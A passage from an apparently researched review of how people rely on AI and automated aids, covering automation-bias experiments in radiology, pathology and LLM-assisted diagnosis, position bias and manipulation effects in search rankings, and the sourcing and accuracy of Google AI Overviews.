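Newer experiments use aids that classify images or extract data. In the best-known one, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

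| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drops are large, but they overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The left-hand column shows how radiologists did with correct suggestions, which presumably helped them, so each drop combines the loss of that help with the damage from wrong advice. Separating the two would require a third column for radiologists who received no suggestion. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and that wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

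*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how pathologists responded to a working AI system, including the errors it made itself. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. On average, their estimates were more accurate with the AI. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold when working alone followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side.

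That 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 20 of every 100 estimates, and the pathologists alone had been right in 16 of those. Seven reversals would then mean that the pathologists switched from right to wrong in nearly half of those 16 cases. But some reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Visual estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and a pathologist who says 23% one week might say 27% two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

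The researchers also measured *anchoring*, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand. The AI's figure influenced the pathologists' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, which the researchers called anchoring bias. That label is debatable, because giving the two figures nearly equal weight can be sensible, and the pathologists' estimates improved. It would be a mistake to give the AI's figure the same weight on images where it was badly wrong, but an average weight cannot show whether the pathologists did so.

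Errors by machines that read electrocardiograms have misled clinicians treating patients in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

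*Bias in the Loop* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report*, reports the largest experiment in this group. Its 2,784 participants, none of them doctors, each checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. The researchers planted four types of error, modelled on mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They randomly varied the quality of the first few suggestions, whether participants had to correct an error or only flag it, and whether participants earned more for accuracy.

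People who had to supply the correction accepted more wrong figures. This fits the effort explanation well, because the rule added work only when people disagreed with the AI. A form that asks reviewers to fix whatever they reject may therefore discourage them from rejecting anything. People who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than people who were favourable to it. The researchers had measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week before the task, so the task cannot have produced them, although sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

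### Doctors who consulted a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For each case, they could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources.

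Half of the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unmodified, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
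|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per flawed case on the reasoning score and 37 on the leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the doctors who didn't consult it lost nothing, those who read a flawed recommendation lost about 40 points on the reasoning score.

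The trial attributes this loss to automation bias, but it cannot establish that because it had no group working without ChatGPT. A doctor who rejected every flawed recommendation would still have had no help on those three cases, while a doctor in the other group had a good answer to read. Unless good advice did not help at all, some of the 14 points must come from this missing help, and the trial cannot show how many. Without that comparison group, it also cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done with none.

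The trial shows that the quality of the advice still affected these doctors after 20 hours of training, even though they were free to ignore it and had other sources at hand. It can't show that the training failed, because every participant had it and untrained doctors' performance might have dropped more.

The trial was small, and the cases were fictitious. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 doctors as enrolled, six more than the results cover. If only one case in 20 were flawed and the loss per flawed case stayed the same, the average reasoning score would fall by about 1.4 points. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested a way to prompt doctors to be more careful.

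### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also ignore many computer warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, since hospital software warns about interactions that are trivial or already known to the doctor. But the habit of overriding alerts can carry over to warnings that matter, as Parasuraman and Riley argued about false alarms.

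False alarms give people a reason to distrust an algorithm, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people also abandon one that clearly outperforms the alternative. In most of their five experiments, participants predicted how well business students had done from their application data. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off each one was. Participants then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's predictions or on a human's, in most experiments their own. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

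This looks like the opposite of what happened in the cockpit studies. One difference is that Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors and the pilots mostly didn't. A forecast of a student's performance is almost never exactly right, so anyone who gets feedback will see the model miss repeatedly. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may never learn that there was no fire. Seeing a system's errors may therefore move people from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. Chatbot users rarely get feedback on the answers, so most of them would be in the pilots' position.

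Lost trust in an automated aid can be slow to return. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which an aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials, yet users' trust in it fell throughout. Trust rose in another group, whose aid started at 70%. These results are ratings of trust, not measures of how much people relied on the aid.

People get less from a good aid than they could. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley had participants sort signals into two classes with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% reliable aids improved their performance, but participants in such experiments generally fall well short of what they could achieve by combining the aid's judgement with their own in the statistically best way.

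The clearest medical example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians could use a language model, and half had only their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls this sobering for advocates of human–AI collaboration.

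The doctors in Goh's study evidently left most of the model's advantage unused, but underreliance may not fully explain this. They had to decide what to ask, whereas the researchers wrote the prompts when they tested the model alone. A doctor who types in two symptoms and gets a vague reply has received worse advice than the researchers did, and would be right to give it little weight. Participants in Qazi's trial were given ready-made recommendations, which had a large effect. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms also have to decide what to tell it.

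### Time pressure, workload and expertise

Some experiments have found that people rely more on an aid when time is short, but others, as Rosbach and colleagues note in their review of the literature, found that they rely on it less. In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of the images. This did not make pathologists reverse correct judgements more often, but it did make them rely more on the AI in general, and the reversals that occurred took them further from the truth. Part of the conflict between studies may come from how long the advice takes to use. A number already on the screen saves time, but a hurried person may skip a recommendation that they must open, read and interpret.

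Findings on workload also conflict. Extra tasks greatly affected people watching for rare failures, but doctors making a single diagnosis have also shown automation bias. Lyell and Coiera's explanation based on mental load would reconcile these results, but a proper test would vary both the number of tasks and the difficulty of checking in the same experiment.

Experience usually helps people resist automation bias. It did for Dratsch's radiologists, and Rosbach's more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect (an odds ratio of 0.09), though its authors want larger studies to confirm this. Goddard's doctoral thesis describes a theory that predicts this pattern, in which decision aids worsen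 novices' biases and reduce those of experts.

The airline pilots were experts, however, and nearly all of them shut down the engine. Experience with the task and experience with the aid may have opposite effects. A radiologist who has read mammograms for years has grounds for disagreeing with the computer, while a pilot whose computer has nearly always been right has grounds for not checking it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* similarly says that in hospitals, confidence in one's own decisions reduces reliance on technology, but familiarity with the technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts.

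Some of the apparent benefit of expertise may come from caring about the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The survey suggests that many of those workers may have done the minimum needed to get paid. Experts might do the same on a task that doesn't matter to them.

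## How ranked search results steer attention and belief

A diagnostic aid recommends an action, while the order of search results amounts to advice about what to read first. Most people take that advice. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, cite a 2014 analysis of Google searches in which the top result received 31% of all clicks and the first five received more than two-thirds.

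*Position bias* is the tendency to look at and click higher-ranked results regardless of their quality. Favoring higher-ranked results need not be a mistake, since a good search engine puts the best pages first. To measure position bias, researchers have to separate the effect of a page's rank from the effect of its quality. They also want to know whether rank changes what people believe, which is harder to show because people can click a result without believing what it says.

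### How clicks depend on rank

The simplest account of position bias is the examination model, which rests on the observation that people can click only what they have looked at:

chance of a click = chance that the searcher looks at that rank × chance that the result seems relevant to someone who looks

Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first result and 30% look at the fifth. Page A seems relevant to 50% of the people who see it, and page B to 80%. If A is first and B is fifth, then in 100 searches A gets 90 × 0.5 = 45 clicks and B gets 30 × 0.8 = 24. A search engine that used click counts to measure quality would rate A above B and keep it on top, where it would keep getting more clicks.

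Engineers can correct for this by showing the same page at different ranks. Page A would get 45 clicks in first place and 15 in fifth. The page hasn't changed, so under the model, the whole threefold difference comes from how many people looked. Dividing each page's clicks by the share of searchers who look at its rank then recovers the 50% and the 80%.

The second term in the formula represents how relevant a result seems from its title and extract. Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, distinguish this from how satisfied people are after they click. A misleading extract can lead people to click on a useless page.

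In this basic version, the chance that a searcher looks at a result depends only on its rank. In the *cascade model*, it depends on the results above, because the searcher starts at the top, judges each result in turn, clicks the first one that seems relevant and leaves. The chance of a click on the third result is therefore the chance that it seems relevant, multiplied by the chance that neither of the first two did.

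Suppose each of the top three results seems relevant to half the people who see it. Then imagine replacing the first with a poor result that seems relevant to only 10%. In the cascade model, 100 searchers would click as follows:

| | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result on top | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Poor result on top | 10 | 45 | 22.5 |

The second and third results get almost twice as many clicks, although their rank and content have not changed. In the basic model, they would get the same number as before.

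Craswell and Taylor (2008) tested such predictions in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording the clicks. Simple models, in which some people click the top result indiscriminately or attention fades down the page, fit the data poorly. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. If it is right, much of the top result's advantage comes from people stopping once they find something good enough, without looking at the results below it.

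The cascade model is too simple to describe a whole search. It allows only one click, and it assumes that people who have not clicked always read on, although some give up or type a new query. Later models relax both assumptions.

Many of those later models still assume that a result is equally relevant to everyone who types the same query. Srikant and colleagues found that this is false for the advertisements beside search results. Someone who types the name of a camera may want to buy it or only to read about it. The researchers examined searches in which a person had clicked an advertisement low on the page, and so had presumably looked at the ones above. In these searches, an advertisement got about 2.7 times as many clicks, relative to the number expected, if the person had also clicked one higher up. People had probably looked at the advertisement whether or not they had clicked one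 higher up, so differences in looking cannot easily explain the gap. Click records therefore reflect both what people noticed and what they wanted, and researchers have tracked people's eyes to separate the two.

### Reordering results without telling anyone

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had Cornell undergraduates use Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the first phase, which yielded 29 usable eye-tracking recordings, the students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more often.

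In the second phase, the researchers intercepted Google's pages and changed some before the students saw them. One group got the normal order, one got the top two results swapped, and one got the whole list reversed. None of the 22 students suspected anything. Other people, who saw the results in a scrambled order or without their ranks, judged which looked more relevant. The table shows the number of pages on which students clicked just one of the top two results.

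| Order shown | Which result judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Both rank and relevance influenced which result students clicked. They chose the better result more often when it was listed first than when it was listed second, but they also clicked the second result more often when it was the better one.

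Joachims and colleagues concluded in 2005 that people have substantial trust in a search engine's ability to judge relevance. Their longer account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), presents trust only as a conjecture about why position matters. The later wording is easier to defend. In the first phase of the study, the eye tracker recorded a look at the second result before only 57% of clicks on the first. The tracker missed some looks, but in many cases the student had probably clicked before comparing the two results. The cascade model predicts this behavior, which requires no particular trust in Google beyond starting at the top.

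When the results were listed in reverse order, students only partly made up for the bad ranking. They looked further down the page, and the average position of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But those results were less relevant, with an average rank of 2.45 in the judges' relevance ranking, compared with 2.10 when the list was in its normal order. Students also clicked less often. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues similarly report in *In Google we trust* that students examined degraded results more closely but were less successful.

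These papers probably shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) describes a study of 22 Cornell undergraduates with ten questions each, which matches the second phase of the Joachims experiment, and the papers share several authors. The statistical tests treat each page as independent, although each student contributed many pages. Craswell and Taylor found that rank affects clicks on a live search engine, so the evidence for that effect doesn't depend on this small experiment. The eye-tracking adds evidence about what people had seen when they clicked.

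In April 2016 Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the design with 25 students in Germany. Position had more effect than relevance on which results the students looked at, but much less effect on which ones they clicked. When the researchers swapped the top two results, about 55% of first clicks went to the second position, which now held Google's original top result. When they reversed the list, about half went to the last result. Students with reversed lists spent 38 seconds on the results page, compared with 17 seconds for those with normal lists.

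Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that searchers may have become more capable in the intervening decade. Most of their students were also studying library and information management, and may have taken courses on web searching. Another possible reason is that the students rated relevance themselves after each task, and people may give higher ratings to results they have already chosen. Half the tasks asked for a particular website, so the right result was easy to recognise from its title or address. Recognising a zoo's homepage in tenth place is easier than judging results about whether a treatment works.

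### Is it effort or belief?

People may favour high-ranked results because looking further takes effort, or because they believe that higher results are better. Both reasons lead to the same clicks, but their effects differ if the ranking gets worse. Suppose a shop starts putting its most profitable and worst-value products at the top of the page. Customers who click the top products because they expect good value will stop once they learn that the order has changed, but those who click them to avoid scrolling will continue.

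Secretly shuffling the results doesn't separate these causes, because people already have beliefs about the ranking. The students in the Cornell experiment had formed theirs by using the real Google, and on the unaltered pages they had reason to favour the first result. Judges preferred it to the second on 36 of those pages, preferred the second on 20, and found no difference on the rest.

Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, separated the two causes by telling some people that the order was random. Participants repeatedly chose one of several products, each worth the sum of two bonuses. They could see the first bonus for free, but had to spend a point to see the second. The experiment compared three conditions:

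- *Random order, and participants knew it.* Any remaining preference for high-ranked products should come from effort, since the rank told people nothing.
- *Random order, but nobody told the participants.* They could still bring a belief from elsewhere that higher means better.
- *Products roughly sorted by the hidden bonus, but nobody told the participants.* They could bring such a belief, and could also learn from experience that here it was true.

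Both causes mattered, and belief explained much of the preference for high ranks. In the sorted condition, this preference grew over the rounds as people learned that the order was informative.

A second study changed the order partway through without telling participants. When a sorted list became random, people kept favouring the top items for several rounds. In another version, the two worst products moved into the top two places. Fong and colleagues then estimated how much buyers would lose from such a change. The predicted loss was 3.3% of the benefit to buyers in a model that attributed the whole preference for high ranks to effort, but only 0.84% in a model where people learned about the ranking. The final version of *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, published in *Management Science*, still concludes that both effort and belief contribute to the preference.

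In a follow-up study reported in *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle raised the expected returns to searching about fourfold. People looked at more products, but their preference for high-ranked ones did not change. Higher stakes may therefore lead people to search more without relying less on rank.

The smaller estimate of harm depends on people finding out when a ranking has become worse. The participants saw a product's exact value as soon as they clicked on it, yet still took several rounds to adjust. According to the appendix, people would probably learn more slowly where quality is harder to assess. Someone who reads a confidently written but false page about a medicine may never learn it was false, and so may have no reason to trust the ranking less.

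Glick and Seabright found that rank affects clicks partly by controlling what people notice, but mainly because the search engine's reputation takes the place of the individual website's. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) makes the same distinction in a theoretical model, where a product's prominence saves a buyer the cost of searching and also conveys information if the buyer thinks prominence depends on quality.

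As with other aids, relying on rank is sensible when rank usually tracks quality and checking takes a lot of effort. It becomes a problem when people keep doing it for questions where the search engine is less reliable, or where "best" has no agreed meaning.

### From clicks to opinions

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments that tested whether biased search rankings change how people would vote. The experiments had 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, searched for more information with a mock search engine, and then stated their preference again. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but the order differed by group. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first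 and pages favouring the rival last, a second group saw the opposite order, and a control group saw a mixture.

After searching, the groups shown biased rankings moved towards whichever candidate the rankings favoured, even when people showed no sign of noticing the bias. Epstein and Robertson called this the *search engine manipulation effect*.

In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li repeated the procedure in 2024 with 1,137 US residents and three topics unrelated to elections: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They excluded people with strong opinions on the topic. Participants read brief summaries of both sides, gave their opinions, searched for up to 15 minutes and gave their opinions again.

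The main outcome was *manipulation power*, the percentage increase in the number of people who favour a view after seeing rankings that favour it:

manipulation power = (number who favour the promoted view afterwards − number who favoured it before) ÷ number who favoured it before

The three experiments gave values of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. Each value is the percentage increase in the number of people favouring the promoted view, not the share of participants who changed their minds. If 50 of 100 people favoured that view before searching, a value of 25% means that 62 or 63 favoured it afterwards, a net change of about one person in eight. If only 20 favoured it at first, 25 did afterwards, a net change of one person in 20.

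Manipulation power also measures only which side people favour, not how strongly. Someone who barely preferred one side can switch after a small change of opinion, and these experiments deliberately recruited people without strong opinions. Manipulation power can therefore be large even if most people's opinions change only slightly. Epstein and Li did find corresponding changes in how persuasive participants found each view and how much they trusted it, so the effect wasn't limited to a single forced choice.

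The experiments provide good evidence that biased results can move undecided people during one session, but much weaker evidence about elections. Epstein and Robertson's American participants knew little about the Australian election candidates they judged, although the Indian experiment used undecided voters during a real campaign. Participants answered immediately after searching, with no time for news, friends or rival campaigns to influence them. Epstein and Robertson also found vote margins as high as 80% in some demographic groups, but the most extreme result among many subgroups is likely to overstate the true effect.

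The design also doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Because articles favoring one side came first and articles favoring the other came last, people who read only the first page of results saw a one-sided selection. They might have reacted the same way to those articles in any order.

### Order effects and exposure effects

The manipulation effect could be an *order effect*, in which people give more weight to results higher in the list, even if they read just as much from each side. It could also be an *exposure effect*, in which people move towards the view they have read more of, whatever the order.

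To separate an order effect from an exposure effect, an experiment needs people who read a balanced set of results in a biased order. Suppose a page lists five results in favour of zoos, then five against. An exposure effect would not change the views of someone who reads all ten, but an order effect would shift them towards favouring zoos. Either effect would cause the same shift in someone who reads only the top three, because all three favour zoos.

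Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to create this situation. They analysed the answers of 364 people with mild views on one of five topics, including zoos, bottled water and whether obesity is a disease. Everyone saw ten results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes on them. In the *little bias* condition, the two sides were mixed. In the *extreme bias* condition, all five results for one side came above all five for the other. The lists favoured the supporting side for half the participants and the opposing side for the rest.

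Participants rated their attitudes on a seven-point scale before and after. About 70% moved by at least one point, but the average size of the shift did not differ significantly between the levels of bias. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured by more than eight to one the hypothesis that ranking had no effect. People with a more biased list also did not perceive its results as less diverse.

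However, this main test could easily have missed an effect of ranking, because it measured how far people moved but not in which direction. Suppose that with a mixed list, five of ten people move one point towards supporting zoos and five move one point away. With a list that puts the arguments for zoos first, all ten might move one point towards supporting them. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, although the ranking has made a large difference. Draws and colleagues ignored direction because half the lists favoured each side, so opposite movements would have cancelled out in a simple average. They could have avoided this by counting movement towards the favoured side as positive.

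In a further analysis that they had not planned in advance, they did look at direction:

| Ranking bias | Share of clicked results that were supportive (supporting side higher / opposing side higher) | Average attitude change (supporting side higher / opposing side higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 |
| Moderate | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 |

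The two groups' attitudes diverged as the bias increased, differing by about two-thirds of a point in the extreme condition (p = 0.01). This is only suggestive, because the researchers ran several such analyses and had set a stricter threshold of 0.006 for their planned tests. But it would be wrong to cite the study as evidence that rank has no effect on attitudes.

The ranking may have had this effect by changing what people read. They clicked more often near the top, so they read an unbalanced selection from a balanced page. Across the whole experiment, people who clicked a larger share of supportive results moved further towards support (a correlation of 0.34). This is consistent with an exposure effect but doesn't prove one, because participants chose what to click, and someone who was starting to favour a view might have clicked more pages that supported it. However, prior attitudes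 do not explain the choices, since people who leaned towards one side at the start did not click more results from that side.

To better isolate the effect of order, Draws and colleagues looked at the 77 people who had read equal numbers of results from each side. Their attitudes did not differ according to which side the list favoured. This doesn't rule out an order effect, because with so few people, and with attitude changes that varied by more than a point from person to person, the comparison could have missed a difference of half a point.

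Draws and colleagues suggest that their balanced page was too weak a manipulation to produce the effect found in earlier studies, where one side had a majority on the first page. If that is right, the results don't conflict, because rank influences which pages people open and the balance of what they read influences their opinions. A search engine could then prevent much of the effect by balancing the first page, provided that people read enough of it.

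### Questions with right answers

Medical questions show more clearly than opinions about zoos whether search helps or harms people, because the answers can be marked right or wrong. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions about the Efficacy of Medical Treatments*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked people whether each of ten treatments worked. They biased the search results towards correct or incorrect information, and included a control condition with no results.

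People answered correctly 43% of the time without search results, 65% with results biased towards correct information, and 23% with results biased towards incorrect information. Misleading results were therefore worse than none, which Qazi's trial of doctors could not test because it had no condition without results.

As in the manipulation experiments, most of the results favored one side, so the study does not isolate the effect of rank. It also can't show how often real searches mislead people, because that depends on how often most of the results in a real search are wrong. The gain and loss in accuracy were similar in size, which suggests that participants followed the majority of the results and had little ability of their own to tell good medical information from bad, which is called discrimination in studies of other aids.

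People also use search to check what they have already read. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on whether this helps people judge recent news articles. Searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the first experiment, the relative increase was about 19%, so if 30 of 100 people would have believed a false article without searching, about 36 would after searching.

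Aslett and colleagues also recorded some participants' search results and found that the harmful effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. They attribute this to *data voids*, topics on which almost all the pages a search engine can return are unreliable. When a false story is a day or two old, several sites may have repeated it and none refuted it. People who searched for the article's own headline or web address were more likely to get unreliable results, presumably because those words matched the sites that had copied the story.

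The experiments randomly varied whether people searched, but not the quality of what they found, so the evidence that searching affects belief is stronger than the evidence for why it does. People who find bad sources may differ from others in how they search or in what they already believe. Searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality sources, so it seems to have made people more ready to believe unfamiliar stories in general, rather than better at telling true ones from false.

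A search can also persuade people to abandon a correct judgement. The calculation of when a check is worth doing left this out, because it assumed that a check either fixes an error or does nothing. Suppose someone judges 90 of 100 claims correctly, and checking all of them fixes 8 of the 10 errors but turns 5% of the correct judgements into wrong ones. Checking then creates 4.5 new errors, for a net gain of 3.5 correct judgements. If it turned 9% of the correct judgements into wrong ones instead, the person would end up slightly worse off even if checking took no time.

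Searching is a way to verify a claim only if it brings in independent evidence, which five sites repeating the same false report do not provide. Someone checking a claim would usually do better to search for the underlying event or for a source that would have its own record of it, such as the clubs' fixture lists in the West Midlands case.

### Which links are well supported

The evidence that rank influences what people look at and click is strong, because it comes from live search engines as well as laboratories. How much rank matters depends on the task. People will pass over the top results if they can easily recognise what they want further down, so position bias should be greatest on questions where titles and extracts reveal little about quality. Fong and colleagues' experiments make it fairly clear that some of rank's influence comes from a learned belief that higher-ranked results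 are better.

There is good evidence that a one-sided selection of search results can change people's opinions, at least for an hour and among those who had no firm view. Pogacar's experiment found a similar effect on factual judgements, which the results could make more or less accurate. It is much less certain how long such changes last and how much competing sources reduce them.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that people believe a page more because it came first, which is what the phrase "manipulation by ranking" most readily suggests. No experiment here clearly separates that effect from the simpler possibility that people read the first pages and not the others. If exposure explains most of the effect, an AI summary that a search company places above the results could influence belief simply because it is the only thing people read, even if they trust it no more than a web page.

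## What an AI summary above the results changes

With a ranked list, people have to open a page before they can read much about their question. An AI summary appears without being requested and gives them an answer before they choose a result. Most of the research concerns AI Overviews, which Google launched in 2024. Google says they now reach more than two billion people.

### How Google produces and places a summary

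Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, outline how Google says it produces an overview. Google's systems first assess whether a summary would add anything to the ordinary results and is likely to be good, using unpublished criteria. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes a passage from pages the search system has retrieved and adds links to pages that should support it. The typical overview has eight links. A computer shows at most three until the user asks for more, and a phone may show none, as Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. In Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), more than 80% of overviews appeared above all the ordinary results.

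An overview draws on some sources that are missing from the results below it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that about 30% of the sites overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared individual pages and found that only about 18% of all the pages listed in either the overview or the ordinary results were in both. This could help a careful reader, because the results may contain evidence that the overview did not use, but someone who stops at the overview will not learn that the results list different pages.

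Disagreement between sources is also easier to miss. Google's overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, it drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave conflicting information. A person who had opened two of those pages might have noticed the conflict. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of overviews on contested questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming, opened with a yes or a no, although some may have presented the other side further down.

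A publisher's name matters less when a Google AI overview restates its claim. In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, an overview named Paul the winner. Only one of its several cited sources, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won. In a ranked list, the account's name would have appeared beside the claim.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI answers varied less than ordinary results in every category of search they examined. The difference remained when they had one model paraphrase a sample of both kinds of text to remove differences in style. But this need not reduce the variety of what people go on to read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post, some of whom saw an AI answer above the newspaper's own search results. It concludes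 that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse. All the articles came from one newspaper, however, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a summary combines material from publishers of differing reliability.

### How often summaries appear

Estimates of how often Google shows an overview differ widely, mainly because researchers have looked at different searches.

| Searches | Date | Share with an overview |
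|---|---|---|
| US adults' own searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | March 2025 | 18% |
| A fixed set of queries, run for the US (Aral and colleagues) | 2025 | 67% |
| Representative queries from real users (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Trending queries (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| US desktop users' own searches (Agarwal and Sen) | January–February 2026 | 42% |
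| Trending queries (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Trending queries are mostly short and topical. Of the 55,393 that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran, half were about sport and fewer than 8% were questions. Google showed an overview for 64.7% of the questions but only 9.5% of the other queries. If half the queries had been questions and these two rates had stayed the same, Google would have shown an overview for 37% of all queries instead of 13.7%.

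Google also seems to show overviews less often for new stories. Grossman and colleagues found them for 4.8% of queries that had been trending for less than five days and 12.7% of older ones. The contrast is even greater for politics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery got an overview for 7.5% of trending political queries, while Grossman and colleagues got one for 93.8% of questions about what a particular politician is known for.

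Agarwal and Sen's 42% is probably the best guide to how often Americans searching on a computer currently see an AI summary, because it comes from searches that people made for their own purposes. Their participants all used Chrome and had signed up for paid online studies, so the figure may not apply to everyone. It is more than twice the 18% from a year earlier, and at least some of that growth must be real, because the US share rose from 42% to 67% when Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025.

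People therefore see overviews most often when they ask a full question, which they may be more likely to do when they know little about the subject. If so, overviews appear most often to the people least able to judge them.

### Right answers and supporting links

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure whether Google's AI overviews were correct and whether the pages they linked to supported them. The two can differ, because a correct overview can link to pages that don't support it and a wrong one can accurately repeat a false page. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The searches used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers.

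| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers not fully supported by their links | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 40% |

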